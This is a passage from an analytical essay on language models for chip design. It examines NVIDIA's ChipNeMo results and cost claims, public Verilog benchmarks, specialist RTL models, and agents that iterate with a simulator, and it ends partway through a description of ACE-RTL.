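The next table gives the application results. Its last two columns both show ChipNeMo-70B with SteerLM, but only the model in the last column had the 1,430 in-house examples in its final training.

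| Task and scale | LLaMA2-70B-Chat | GPT-4 | ChipNeMo, general examples only | ChipNeMo, with in-house examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot without documents (1–7) | 1.81 | 2.84 | 5.12 | 4.80 |
| Chatbot with documents (1–7) | 3.86 | 4.52 | 5.68 | 5.26 |
| Python scripts, easy (pass@5) | 0% | 0% | 19% | 49% |
| Python scripts, medium (pass@5) | 0% | 0% | 11% | 32% |
| Python scripts, hard (0–10) | 0.1 | 0.0 | 1.4 | 3.6 |
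| Tcl scripts, easy (pass@5) | 7% | 20% | 29% | 45% |
| Tcl scripts, medium (pass@5) | 4% | 52% | 52% | 56% |
| Tcl scripts, hard (0–10) | 0.0 | 1.1 | 2.4 | 2.9 |
| Technical bug summary (1–7) | 4.35 | 6.30 | 5.00 | 5.05 |
| Bug summary for managers (1–7) | 4.95 | 6.25 | 5.35 | 5.25 |
| Suggesting who should fix the bug (1–7) | 5.00 | 6.00 | 5.45 | 4.27 |

ChipNeMo outperformed GPT-4 on the chatbot and the scripts, as the abstract claims. The abstract also calls its bug summaries "competitive", which is generous, since they scored about a point below GPT-4's on a seven-point scale. The chatbot's headline score of 6.0 matches ChipNeMo's average on the questions for which the search had found the right passage, but its average over all the questions was 5.68.

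### Knowledge or skill?

GPT-4 scored 0% on the easy and medium Python tasks because the library is private. One of the paper's example tasks is to write a script that counts the flip-flops in a given rectangle of the layout. The script takes only a few lines, but even an excellent programmer couldn't write it without knowing the names of the library's functions. ChipNeMo had been trained on the library's code and GPT-4 had not. That training is useful to NVIDIA, but the scores are weak evidence of which model was better at programming.

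The Tcl tasks are a fairer comparison, because the timing analyser is a commercial product and GPT-4 had probably seen some code for it. The two models were nearly level on the medium tasks. GPT-4 also had to write its scripts without retrieved documents. Retrieval raised ChipNeMo's score from 45% to 84% on the easy Tcl tasks and from 56% to 85% on the medium ones, and it might have raised GPT-4's scores too. GPT-4 did much better than ChipNeMo on the bug reports, which required the least private knowledge because most of what the model needed was in the prompt.

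Most of ChipNeMo's lead came from access to NVIDIA's information, but the chatbot results are good evidence that in 2024 this wasn't the whole explanation. If it were, a general model with a good search system would do just as well, and nobody would need to train a specialist. GPT-4 scored 4.52 with NVIDIA's documents in the prompt, while ChipNeMo scored 5.12 with no documents. Even where the search had found the right passage, ChipNeMo led by 6.02 to 4.77. A short passage often leaves out background that an employee would have. For example, one passage in the paper names a support group for build problems without explaining that the name is a mailing list. A model that has read thousands of other NVIDIA documents can fill in such gaps.

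Retrieval also hurt in some tests, lowering ChipNeMo's score on the hard scripts from 3.6 to 2.3 in Python and from 2.9 to 0.8 in Tcl. Liu and colleagues conclude that search methods made for ordinary text work poorly on code, and that training matters more where good examples are scarce. That conclusion was fair for the search systems of the time, but it applies less well to an agent that can open the manual, run the script, read the error message and look something else up. Neither ChipNeMo nor GPT-4 worked that way in these tests.

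All of the application tests were NVIDIA's own. Its designers wrote the chatbot questions from its documents, and outsiders can't repeat the tests because the material is secret. I don't think this was bad faith, since a company that wants to know whether a model can answer questions about its chips has to write those questions itself. But NVIDIA also sells the hardware and software for training such models, and Merritt's announcement ends by inviting other companies to use them to build their own models.

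### The cost study

Later in 2024, NVIDIA researchers returned to the argument from cost. *Assessing Economic Viability* (Sharma, Ene and colleagues, 2024) compared ChipNeMo-70B with two newer general models, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. Four of its six authors had also worked on the ChipNeMo paper. The test consisted of more than 25 medium and more than 25 hard tasks, each to write a Tcl script for a timing analyser, such as one that finds every wire with more than one driver. Engineers rated the scripts from 0 to 10. ChipNeMo scored 79% for accuracy, GPT-4 Turbo 70% and Claude 3 Opus 68%. On about fifty tasks, ChipNeMo's nine-point lead over GPT-4 Turbo is equivalent to four or five more perfect scripts.

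Sharma and colleagues then claim that ChipNeMo lowers the total cost of ownership by 90% to 95%. They assume 175 engineers who use the model on 120 days over six months. At 30 questions a day this makes 175 × 30 × 120 = 630,000 questions, which they round to 600,000. Each question uses 1,000 tokens, for a total of 600 million. They price a million tokens at $30 for GPT-4 Turbo, $40 for Claude 3 Opus and $1 for ChipNeMo, and add $208 for ChipNeMo's training:

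GPT-4 Turbo: 600 × $30 = $18,000

Claude 3 Opus: 600 × $40 = $24,000

ChipNeMo: 600 × $1 + $208 = $808

The arithmetic is right and gives a saving slightly above 95%, but the $208 covers only a small part of the training. It is the price of 104 hours on an A100 at $2 an hour, and training ChipNeMo-70B took 21,340 hours. Sharma and colleagues count only the 120 million training tokens, out of 24 billion, that relate to this timing analyser. At the same hourly price, training the model cost $42,680 in total, and the last column of this table uses that figure instead of the $208.

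| Questions in six months | GPT-4 Turbo | Claude 3 Opus | ChipNeMo as published | ChipNeMo with all its training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300,000 | $9,000 | $12,000 | $508 | $42,980 |
| 600,000 | $18,000 | $24,000 | $808 | $43,280 |
| 1,000,000 | $30,000 | $40,000 | $1,208 | $43,680 |

With its full training cost, ChipNeMo is the most expensive of the three at every level of use in the study. There is a case for using the smaller training figure, because the same model also answers questions and summarises bugs, and part of the cost belongs to those uses. But the saving then depends on how much engineers use the model for those other tasks. ChipNeMo saves $29 per million tokens compared with GPT-4 Turbo, so recovering $42,680 takes about 1.47 million questions. At 30 questions a day each, about 410 engineers would recover the cost in six months, or about 300 if the alternative is Claude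 3 Opus. A company as large as NVIDIA could easily reach that level of use, but a start-up with twenty designers could not.

The result depends even more on the price of $1 per million tokens, which the study doesn't derive. In the usual 16-bit format, a model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes, so it needs at least two of the largest A100s, which together cost $4 an hour at the study's own price. ChipNeMo's $600 for 600 million tokens would rent them for 150 hours. But engineers ask questions throughout the working day, and keeping both A100s on for all 120 days would cost $11,520. Even if training cost only $208, the saving against GPT-4 Turbo would then fall from 96% to about 35%. The $1 price holds only if other work keeps the A100s busy the rest of the time.

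The study leaves out the cost of staff. Experts wrote the in-house examples, others collected and cleaned the data, and the ChipNeMo paper has 42 authors. A few weeks of one engineer's salary would exceed the total of the published ChipNeMo column. GPT-4 Turbo would also have cost little, about $100 per engineer for six months at the average level of use. Sharma and colleagues mention possible savings of millions of dollars, but the largest saving in their table is less than $39,000.

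At these prices, accuracy matters much more than cost, because a wrong script can easily waste $100 of an engineer's time. In 2024 this favoured ChipNeMo, which was more accurate on this test. But a more accurate general model would also be worth buying, even at thirty times the price.

General models have since become cheap as well. *ChipBench* (2026), a benchmark that includes Verilog writing, recorded a cost of one cent for about 46,000 tokens from a DeepSeek coding model that isn't specific to hardware. At that rate, about 22 cents per million tokens, the study's average workload would cost around $130, compared with $600 for ChipNeMo excluding training. The DeepSeek model solved 29.3% of the Verilog problems at the first attempt, while Claude 4.5 Opus solved 30.7% but cost over 200 times more per token. The benchmark didn't include NVIDIA's Tcl tasks, so it doesn't show which model would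 do best on them, but a low running cost no longer requires a specialist model. Training one's own model still has the practical advantage of keeping confidential designs away from outside suppliers.

### A specialist made from a general model

Like most domain-adapted models, ChipNeMo was trained on broad data, and it could still answer general questions about as well as LLaMA2, its base model. The 70-billion-parameter version scored 69.4 on MMLU, against 68.6 for LLaMA2. However, NVIDIA allowed its use only within the company.

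ChipNeMo also depended on progress in general models. The larger, unadapted LLaMA2-70B beat ChipNeMo-13B on scripts, bug reports, general circuit design and Verilog, and lost only on questions about NVIDIA's own designs. Liu and colleagues also found that better base models led to better specialists, and that larger models gained more from the specialist training. A company that wants a better specialist model therefore has a reason to want better general models, so ChipNeMo's success gives little support to the hope of keeping chip-design AI narrow.

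### What NVIDIA's engineers use now

Dally spoke about ChipNeMo again at NVIDIA's GTC conference in 2026, along with a sister model called BugNeMo. According to PC Gamer, he said that NVIDIA had trained them on its architecture specifications and the RTL of every GPU it had ever designed. He said one of the biggest gains was that junior designers could ask the model how a texture unit works instead of taking up a senior colleague's time. The 2023 chatbot had the same role, and it was in this role that tests had shown the clearest advantage over GPT-4. Dally's comments are an executive's account rather than a measurement, but they are consistent with those test results.

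It is less clear whether the engineers still use these models. Tom's Hardware quotes Dally in the past tense, "We had a series of LLMs", but he described the benefit to junior designers in the present tense. *How Nvidia Uses AI to Design Chips*, a summary of his remarks, describes both models as versions of LLaMA 2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters. If that is correct, NVIDIA was describing its small specialist models, not the 70-billion-parameter model that had beaten GPT-4.

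The largest saving Dally reported came from a learned optimiser, a reinforcement-learning program called NVCell. Moving a library of 2,500 to 3,000 standard cells to a new manufacturing process used to take eight engineers about ten months, and he said that NVCell now does it overnight on one GPU. Like DSO.ai and Google's placer, NVCell has a single well-defined task and doesn't need a language model.

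NVIDIA has turned to general tools for writing code. According to Dolphin Research's summary of his keynote at the same conference, chief executive Jensen Huang said that all of NVIDIA's engineers use some mix of Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, Codex is OpenAI's (a successor to the 2021 model of the same name), and Cursor is a code editor built around general models. Huang's claim covers software engineers as well as chip designers, and we can't tell from it how much RTL the agents write. He also has an interest in the spread of agents, which use a great deal of NVIDIA's hardware. Still, in 2023 the company had presented its own model as the way to generate code for chip design, and by 2026 its chief executive was praising other companies' general agents.

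The two kinds of model can work together, since a general agent could ask ChipNeMo a question or search the same documents. NVIDIA has continued to work on both specialist and general systems, with ACE-RTL, an agent for writing RTL, and new general models such as Nemotron 3 Ultra. At the Design Automation Conference in July 2026, it announced software that lets agents call its accelerated solvers like any other tool (SiliconANGLE, 2026). In such a system, the specialised part can be a solver the agent runs or a manual it opens, and the language model can stay general.

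## 2024 to 2026: general models overtake on Verilog benchmarks

Outsiders can't repeat NVIDIA's private tests of ChipNeMo, but they can compare models on two public Verilog benchmarks, VerilogEval and RTLLM, both from 2023. GPT-4 solved 43.5% of VerilogEval's problems that year. In March 2026, three newer general models solved between 83% and 88% of a set made up mostly of the same problems, although those scores include some repairs. Specialists also improved, and at least one beat a leading general model at the time.

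### How VerilogEval and RTLLM score a model

VerilogEval takes its 156 problems from the teaching website HDLBits. An easy one asks for a module that reverses the order of eight bits, and the hardest involve complex state machines. Many of the website's exercises rely on pictures, so Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA rewrote them by hand as text, turning circuit diagrams into sentences, waveforms into tables, and state diagrams into lists of transitions. The model has to write a single module that doesn't use any others. An answer passes if it matches the reference design in simulation, which doesn't guarantee that a synthesis tool can turn the code into gates.

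Liu and colleagues made a second set, VerilogEval-machine, for which GPT-3.5 wrote the descriptions from the reference code. They kept a description only if GPT-3.5 could solve the problem from it at least once, which left 143 problems. GPT-4 scored 60.0% on this set, compared with 43.5% on the descriptions written by people. The machine descriptions often follow the code almost line by line, and *VERIRL* (2025), a study of reinforcement learning for Verilog models, leaves them out as unrealistic.

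The modules in RTLLM are longer than those in VerilogEval, averaging 46 lines of code against 16. Its first version had about 30 designs, and its second has 50, covering arithmetic, memory, control and miscellaneous circuits. Unlike VerilogEval, RTLLM also measures the quality of the finished circuit, but the RTLLM figures below are all pass rates.

### NVIDIA's 2024 comparison

GPT-4 led on VerilogEval from the beginning. The best specialist in the 2023 study, a CodeGen model with 16 billion parameters trained on Verilog, scored 28.8%. In *Revisiting VerilogEval*, Pinckney, Batten and colleagues (2024) tested 14 models on a revised version of the benchmark. They corrected 14 problems and added a format that presents the specification as a question. The original format gave the model comments and an unfinished module to complete. The table shows pass@1 in the new format, averaged over 20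 answers to each problem. The prompt for the last column also contained one short worked example.

| Model | Trained mainly for | Parameters | No example | One example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | General use | Undisclosed | 61.4% | 62.6% |
| Llama 3.1 | General use | 405 billion | 57.1% | 58.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | General use | Undisclosed | 61.1% | 56.7% |
| GPT-4 | General use | Undisclosed | 31.7% | 51.4% |
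| Llama 3.1 | General use | 70 billion | 39.0% | 48.5% |
| DeepSeek Coder | Software | 33 billion | 19.5% | 38.1% |
| RTLCoder | Verilog | 6.7 billion | 30.9% | 33.5% |
| Llama 3.1 | General use | 8 billion | 16.8% | 26.5% |
| DeepSeek Coder | Software | 6.7 billion | 22.6% | 25.6% |

RTLCoder was the only Verilog specialist in the comparison. It started from the small DeepSeek Coder in the last row, so its extra training added about eight points. It also beat a slightly larger general model, but GPT-4o led it by 29 points. These results support a specialist for someone who needs a small, cheap model, but not for someone who mainly wants accuracy.

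The scores also depend heavily on the prompt. Adding one worked example raised GPT-4's score by 20 points, more than twice RTLCoder's gain from Verilog training. But an example could also make results worse. In the older format, Llama 3 wrote a set of eight flip-flops correctly in all 20 attempts without an example, but in only one of 20 with one. The other answers lacked the closing keyword `endmodule` or confused clocked logic with unclocked logic. RTLCoder's output also had formatting problems, and Pinckney and colleagues changed the program that extracts the code so that these would not lower its score.

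### The same tests in 2026

All of these models are now obsolete. *From Natural Language to Silicon* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, March 2026) tested newer ones on 202 tasks, 156 from VerilogEval and 46 from RTLLM. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 87.6% of the tasks, GPT-5.4 85.6% and Gemini 3 Flash 82.7%.

These figures include up to two attempts to repair code that failed in simulation, so they aren't pass@1. Fu and colleagues report that repair fixed 33% of the failing Verilog designs. The three models still failed 89 times out of 606, which implies about 133 failures before repair and a first-attempt pass rate of roughly 78%. That is well above GPT-4o's 62.6%, although the task sets and prompts differ. By the end of 2024, agents that could run a simulator had reached about 95% on VerilogEval, so the benchmark can no longer distinguish the best systems by much.

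### CVDP: a wider range of work

NVIDIA's researchers had said that VerilogEval's problems were becoming too easy. In June 2025, *Comprehensive Verilog Design Problems* (Pinckney, Deng and colleagues, 2025) introduced their replacement, a benchmark known as CVDP. About 35 engineers with more than four years' experience wrote 1,313 problems from scratch, and 783 passed the quality checks. The problems cover 13 types of task, including changing existing code, finding bugs, writing tests and answering questions about a design.

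For 617 of the problems, the model gets everything it needs in one prompt and answers once. The other 166 are for agents, which work in an isolated environment where they can open files and run a simulator. In both groups, the engineers supplied only the relevant files, so the benchmark doesn't test whether a model can navigate a large project. The model never sees the program that checks its answer.

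The next table gives launch scores for the single-prompt tasks that require code. Each is a pass@1 score from five answers per problem.

| Task | Problems | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4.1 | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete unfinished RTL | 94 | 34% | 37% | 24% |
| Write RTL from a specification | 78 | 48% | 44% | 31% |
| Modify RTL | 56 | 45% | 37% | 36% |
| Improve RTL (style, area or speed) | 41 | 44% | 32% | 20% |
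| Find and fix a bug | 36 | 53% | 45% | 32% |
| Write test inputs | 68 | 25% | 16% | 21% |
| Write a testbench that checks outputs | 53 | 6% | 10% | 5% |
| Write assertions | 68 | 19% | 12% | 13% |
| All of the above | 494 | 34% | 29% | 23% |

The models did far better at answering questions about a design, with scores mostly around 80%, but another language model graded those answers. They did slightly worse on the agent tasks than on the single-prompt ones, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 29% of the agent tasks. No open-source agent for hardware existed at the time, so Pinckney and colleagues gave the models these tasks as single prompts, like the others. Only the agent tasks include problems that ask the model to build a larger design out of existing modules, and Claude solved 24% of those.

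Many of the failures concerned timing. In one example, a model had to implement brick sort, a simple sorting method that makes as many passes as there are numbers. The model's code followed the method but updated its pass counter one clock cycle late on each pass, so sorting N numbers took N cycles longer than the specification allowed. A software program with the same delay would still be correct, which may explain why a model trained mostly on software makes this kind of mistake.

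*Exploring the Agentic Frontier of Verilog Code Generation* (Yubeaton, Garg and Hegde, 2026) reports the latest scores. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 58.6% of the single-prompt tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 50.7%, GPT Codex-5.3 49.7% and the open-weight Kimi K2.5 47.4%. The best score on the tasks meant for agents was just under 48%.

Gemini's 58.6% is not directly comparable with the 34% at launch, because Yubeaton and colleagues almost certainly left out the three kinds of test writing, which need a commercial simulator. The published single-prompt percentages are all exact fractions of 302, and CVDP has 305 single-prompt problems in the first five categories of the table, which free simulators can check. Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 43% on those five categories, so the best score improved by about 15 points instead of 25, which is still fast progress for less than a year. But this improvement shows little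 about whether models have become better at writing tests, the part of CVDP where they did worst.

### ChipBench: larger modules and reference models

*ChipBench*, from early 2026, has fewer problems but larger circuits. Its 44 Verilog modules average 439 logic cells, against 31 in VerilogEval. Six of them use smaller modules supplied in the prompt, and nine come from open-source processors. For each of its 89 debugging tasks, researchers inserted a fault into a working module. The remaining 132 tasks involve writing a reference model, a program in a language such as Python that predicts what the hardware should output. Engineers run it alongside the RTL and compare the outputs.

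At launch, Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3 Flash had the best pass@1 of any single model for Verilog generation, at 30.7% each. Claude 4.5 Opus led in debugging with 47.5%. The best score for generating Python reference models was only 15.9%, from Claude 4.5 Sonnet. For the six modules built from smaller ones, every model's pass@1 on reference models was zero, even though all of them had been trained on far more Python than Verilog.

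The rankings are less reliable than the finding that scores were low. The overall Verilog score weights the three groups of modules equally, so one more success in the six-module group raises it by 5.6 points. Some results may also reflect faults in the test. Claude 4.5 Sonnet repaired 2.7% of the bugs, while the smaller Claude 4.5 Haiku repaired 34.8%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored lower on Verilog than a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. Perhaps the test program couldn't read Sonnet's and Gemini's answers. General models have also improved since these runs, so the scores describe the start of 2026 rather than a current limit.

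### How the specialists answered

Developers of specialist models needed more training data than the public Verilog used for earlier models, and they mostly got it from general models. RTLCoder, from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, was trained on exercises that its developers generated with help from OpenAI's GPT models. They advertised it as better than GPT-3.5, but GPT-4 was already available and scored higher than RTLCoder in NVIDIA's later tests.

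NVIDIA's CraftRTL (2024) started from StarCoder2, a 15-billion-parameter open-weight model for software code. Its developers concentrated on non-text specifications such as truth tables, state diagrams and waveforms. A program generated many problems of this kind together with their answers, so the answers were correct by construction. Other examples taught the model to repair its typical mistakes. CraftRTL reportedly scored 68.0% on the human version of VerilogEval, against 57.1% for GPT-4o, so a small specialist model beat a leading general model of the time. However, the training suited this test unusually well, because VerilogEval contains many such tables and diagrams.

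In 2025, specialist models adopted reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. NVIDIA's developers made ScaleRTL by training a general reasoning model on billions of tokens of worked hardware problems, and they let it reason for longer when answering. *ACE-RTL* (Deng, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which some of ScaleRTL's developers co-wrote, reports that ScaleRTL achieved the best results of its time on VerilogEval and RTLLM.

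CodeV-R1 (2025) is the clearest case of training with a reward. Its developers first trained a Qwen coding model with 7 billion parameters to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a general model with 671 billion. They then used reinforcement learning, rewarding an answer if its outputs matched those of a reference circuit in an automatically generated test. The CodeV-R1 paper reports scores of 68.6% on VerilogEval's second version and 72.9% on RTLLM. It claims a higher score than DeepSeek-R1, then among the strongest open-weight models, only on RTLLM.

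The best case for specialists on a harder benchmark is ACE-RTL, also from NVIDIA. Deng and colleagues collected about five million public hardware files, kept 157,000 good ones, and used two general models to turn these into 1.7 million exercises. The exercises include writing code from a specification, adding a missing feature and repairing a fault. On CVDP, the trained model, used alone, beat general models such as Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-5, both from 2025, by up to 21 points. This is good evidence that hardware training could still add something when general models were already strong. The full ACE-RTL system adds Claude 4 Sonnet to analyse errors, so it needs a general model while it runs as well as during training.

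Comparisons by a specialist model's own developers can also understate how well general models perform. In *OPENRTLSET*, Wang, Wan and colleagues (2026) report that GPT-3.5 scored 7.6% on VerilogEval-machine and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 11.9%. Liu and colleagues had measured 46.7% for an earlier version of GPT-3.5 on the same benchmark. A difference in prompts or in how the test program reads the answers seems much more likely than a real decline of that size. The scores therefore don't support Wang and colleagues' conclusion that a model with 8 billion parameters can beat Claude.

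### Why the general models improved

Model size explains part of the improvement. In NVIDIA's 2024 comparison, the Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters scored 26.5%, 48.5% and 58.3% with one example in the prompt. But Llama 2, with 70 billion parameters, had scored only 19.2%, so better training more than doubled the score at the same size. Chakravertty, Koshti and colleagues (2026) found in *Benchmarking LLMs for Verilog Design Flows* that a model with 1.1 billion parameters matched one with 8 billion, but their system supplied code templates and repaired many errors automatically, which probably hid much of the difference between the two.

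Another explanation is that skill at writing software carries over to hardware. Liu and colleagues tested this in 2023 by training two versions of CodeGen on the same Verilog exercises. The English version then scored 33.9% on the machine-written problem descriptions, and the multi-language version, which had been trained on much more software code, scored 37.1%. The gain was small, but CodeGen was poor at programming by later standards, so the experiment can't show how much a far better model would gain.

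Newer evidence comes from Fu and colleagues, who gave the models the same 202 tasks in several hardware languages. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 177 in Verilog, 132 in VHDL (the other long-established language), 109 in Bluespec and 93 in PyMTL3, a hardware library for Python. If general programming skill were all that mattered, the Python library should have been one of the easiest. Fu and colleagues attribute the differences largely to how much code in each language the models had seen, though some designs failed because of the programs that translate them into Verilog. Still, some skill evidently carries over, because Claude solved more than half of the Bluespec tasks even though Bluespec became open source only in 2020 and examples are scarce.

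The evidence on reasoning is mixed. It seems to have improved ScaleRTL and CodeV-R1. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored about the same on CVDP with extended reasoning as without it, and OpenAI's reasoning model o1 scored 20%, well below GPT-4.1. In the *ChipBench* tests, DeepSeek's reasoning model was better than its coding model at debugging (44% against 36%) but worse at writing new modules (24% against 29%). Reasoning may help most when the model is given existing code with a known fault.

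Although Verilog data is scarce, specialist developers gain little by searching for every usable file if the files are public. Wang and colleagues found about 81,000 repositories with Verilog code under permissive licences, and obtained 102,000 modules from them. A laboratory that trains on most public code has probably included much of this already. Private code is different because only its owner can train on it, but training on NVIDIA's own RTL did not raise the VerilogEval score of the largest ChipNeMo model.

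Larger models, better training and more hardware code probably all helped general models take the lead. Outsiders can't measure how much each contributed, because the developers of frontier models don't publish how much Verilog they train on. The benchmark scores therefore don't show that hardware data no longer matters.

### Leaked answers and small modules

HDLBits is a public website, and students have had years to post solutions to its exercises, so a model may have seen some of VerilogEval's answers during training. This problem affects specialist models as well as general ones, since both learn from public Verilog. Liu and colleagues also used four of the benchmark's descriptions as examples when they generated exercises for their specialist model.

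Deng and colleagues tried to remove leaked test items from ACE-RTL's training data by discarding any file whose Jaccard similarity to a test item exceeded 0.8. Jaccard similarity is the number of pieces two texts share, divided by the number of distinct pieces in the two combined. If a training file and a test item have ten distinct pieces each, sharing nine gives a similarity of 9/11, or 0.82, and the file is discarded, while sharing eight gives 8/12, or 0.67, and the file is kept. The check catches close copies but can miss a solution with renamed signals. Nobody outside the laboratories can run even this check on the frontier models, because their training data is secret.

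GPT-4o's score fell from around 65% on VerilogEval to 10% in the *ChipBench* tests. Difficulty explains most of this fall better than leakage does, because *ChipBench*'s modules are much harder and also come from public sources (programming-contest websites and open-source processors). CVDP is the least prone to leakage of these tests because engineers wrote its problems from scratch, but its public part has been online since 2025, so newer models could have learned from it.

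The small size of the modules is a more serious weakness, because it limits what even an honest score can show. No module in VerilogEval is longer than 76 lines. ChipBench says that industrial modules typically exceed 10,000 lines, which seems high for a single module, but its own modules average only 62. Every model failed when asked to write a whole design made of several modules, and the task was reduced to writing the top module. A score of 88% on VerilogEval and RTLLM tasks is good evidence that a model can write a counter or a small state machine, but weak evidence that it can write a memory controller that has to work with a dozen other blocks.

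### Finance and medicine

Specialist models in other fields met general competitors even earlier. In 2023 Bloomberg trained BloombergGPT, a 50-billion-parameter model, on a mixture of financial and general text. Later that year, researchers at Queen's University and J.P. Morgan reported that GPT-4 scored 76% on a test of questions about financial reports, where BloombergGPT had scored 43%, although GPT-4 didn't win on every task. In medicine, Google's specialist Med-PaLM 2 scored 86.5% on questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Microsoft researchers then reached 90.2% with GPT-4, using elaborate prompts and no medical training. In 2024 Google adapted its newer Gemini models to medicine and reported 91.1%. The medical case is closer to Verilog than the financial one, because in both medicine and Verilog the specialists regained the lead by starting from a newer general model.

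## 2025 to 2026: agents that write RTL and run the simulator

Most of the Verilog scores so far come from models that answer once. Engineers run their code in a simulator, look at what went wrong and try again. By the end of 2024, researchers had agents doing the same on VerilogEval, and in 2026 they moved on to the harder CVDP tasks. NVIDIA's researchers reported agents that solved 90% or more of the tasks they attempted, while models answering once typically solved about half. However, those agents could see how their code failed the tests used to grade it, and agents without that help have scored much lower.

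### One bug in two rounds

An RTL agent writes a module from a specification. The harness compiles the module and returns any error message to the model. Once the code compiles, the harness simulates it with a testbench and reports where the outputs differ from the expected ones. The model uses the report to revise the code, and the loop continues until the tests pass or the agent reaches a limit on rounds or tokens. Some harnesses also guard against repairs that make the code worse. *VeriTrace* (Liu and Yu, 2026) describes one that keeps a revision only if it reduces the number of mismatches, because a repair to one part of a circuit can easily break another.

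Du, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *SeqFeed*, follow an agent through a bug in an accumulator, a module that adds up a stream of numbers. For the inputs 5 and 10 it should output 15. The sender raises `in_valid` while it offers a number, but the number counts only in a cycle when the receiver is ready too, which the signal `accept` marks. In outline, the faulty code would look like this:

```verilog
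assign accept   = in_valid & in_ready;
assign out_data = sum + in_data;

always @(posedge clk)
  if (rst)           sum <= 0;
  else if (in_valid) sum <= sum + in_data;
```

In the first round the module compiles, but the simulation gives 20. An agent that knows only this could suspect the reset, the output expression or the timing of the comparison. Du and colleagues let the agent search the waveform, the record of each signal's value in each clock cycle. It asks for the cycle in which the module accepts the last number, and finds that `sum` and `in_data` are both 10. The output expression has therefore added correctly, but `sum` should have been 5. The agent then looks up which code changes `sum`, sees that the condition is `in_valid`, and checks the waveform again. These values would fit:

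| Cycle | `in_valid` | `accept` | `in_data` | `sum`, faulty design | `sum`, correct design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 5 |

The receiver wasn't ready in cycle 1, so the sender offered the 5 for two cycles and the module added it twice. In the second round the agent replaces `in_valid` with `accept` in the last line, the simulation gives 15, and the test passes.

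Du and colleagues measured how much such searches help by running three models, each with and without reasoning, on 256 tasks from CVDP, RTLLM and other collections. Agents that could search the waveform and look up signal dependencies had solve rates 8.7 to 18.3 percentage points higher than agents that saw only error messages. The largest gain was for DeepSeek Flash with reasoning, from 53.0% to 71.3%. Without the search tools, this model completed nearly all the tasks it solved within the first 100,000 tokens, and the next 679,000 added only 6.9 points.

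A harness can also record the wrong result for a simulation. *iCoder-27B* (2026) describes cases from training a model with simulator verdicts as the reward. A testbench could end without printing a verdict, and one tried to open a missing input file before it reached the model's code. The training program therefore rewards a design only if the testbench explicitly reports success.

### When a harness lowers the score

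Tools don't help every model. Yubeaton and colleagues first ran seven models on CVDP's agent tasks with all the files in one prompt and no tools. They then gave the models a simple harness with a shell, a compiler and a simulator, where the models had to find the files themselves. For four of the models, they also tested stricter instructions, and then added Yosys and the code checker Verilator. The table shows pass@1.

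| Model | One prompt, no tools | Simple harness | Stricter instructions | More tools as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.4% | 42.4% | 47.6% | 47.4% |
| GPT Codex-5.3 | 42.0% | 45.7% | not tested | not tested |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36.7% | 43.5% | not tested | not tested |
| Kimi K2.5 | 34.1% | 21.7% | 25.0% | 23.9% |
| GLM-4.7 | 27.2% | 28.3% | 27.2% | 28.3% |
| MiniMax | 23.9% | 23.6% | not tested | not tested |
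| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17.4% | 16.3% | 20.7% | 22.8% |

The percentages are consistent with a set of 92 tasks, so one task is worth about 1.1 points. The simple harness lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's score by 5 points and Kimi K2.5's by 12, but raised Claude Opus 4.6's by 7 and GPT Codex-5.3's by 4. Yubeaton and colleagues emphasise the losses, partly because they also compare these scores with the higher scores on CVDP's single-prompt tasks. The single-prompt tasks are different problems, so the comparison within the table is fairer.

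An agent can fail in more ways than a model that answers once, because it also has to find the right files, edit them through shell commands and signal that it has finished. Kimi K2.5 crashed in 39% of its runs. In one of Gemini 3.1 Pro's failures, the agent wrote plausible code for a random-number generator and fixed a compiler problem, but the simulation then printed hundreds of lines of output. The harness added them all to the prompt, which then exceeded the model's limit of about a million tokens.

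The stricter instructions require the agent to read every file, write a plan, make only the planned changes and run the checks, in that order. It may not finish until the code compiles. These instructions cut Gemini 3.1 Pro's crashes from 9.1% to 1.7% and brought its score back to where it had been without tools. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored higher than it had with a single prompt, while Kimi K2.5 recovered only 3 of the 12 points it had lost. Yosys and Verilator added little for any model.

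Gemini 3.1 Pro did no better overall with a compiler and a simulator than with a prompt containing all the files. This may be partly because it ran a simulation in only 18% of its runs with the simple harness. It ran one in 27% of its successful runs and 8% of its unsuccessful ones, but this doesn't prove that simulating caused the success, since an easy design is probably also easier to simulate.

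Yubeaton and colleagues attribute the lower scores of the open-weight models to crashes and poor use of tool output. On easy tasks, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-4.7 did about as well as Gemini 3.1 Pro. On hard tasks, they crashed in 40% and 48% of runs, compared with 10% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. GLM-4.7 compiled its code about six times per run and simulated it nearly three times, far more often than Gemini 3.1 Pro, but solved many fewer tasks, apparently without making much use of the results. The study compares one strong model with three weaker ones, and I would not attribute the gap to openness, because one of the weaker three, Gemini 2.5 Flash, is closed. It crashed almost as often as Kimi K2.5 and scored lowest of all.

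### ACE-RTL: a specialist writes and a general model diagnoses

None of these models was a hardware specialist. ACE-RTL, the NVIDIA system from February 2026, combines a specialist with a general model and divides the work among three components.

The generator, which writes the RTL, is a version of Qwen2.5-Coder, a software-coding model with 32 billion parameters, that Deng and colleagues trained on their 1.7 million hardware exercises. Many of these exercises involve adding a missing feature or making a repair, which is the kind of work that an agent does in later rounds. The training took about 10,000 A100 processor-hours, or about $20,000 at the $2 an hour that NVIDIA assumed in its ChipNeMo cost study.

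The reflector is a general model, Claude 4 Sonnet. When a simulation fails, it receives the specification, the code, the error message, and the expected and actual signal values. It writes a short diagnosis with advice on how to fix the code, but the generator writes the RTL.

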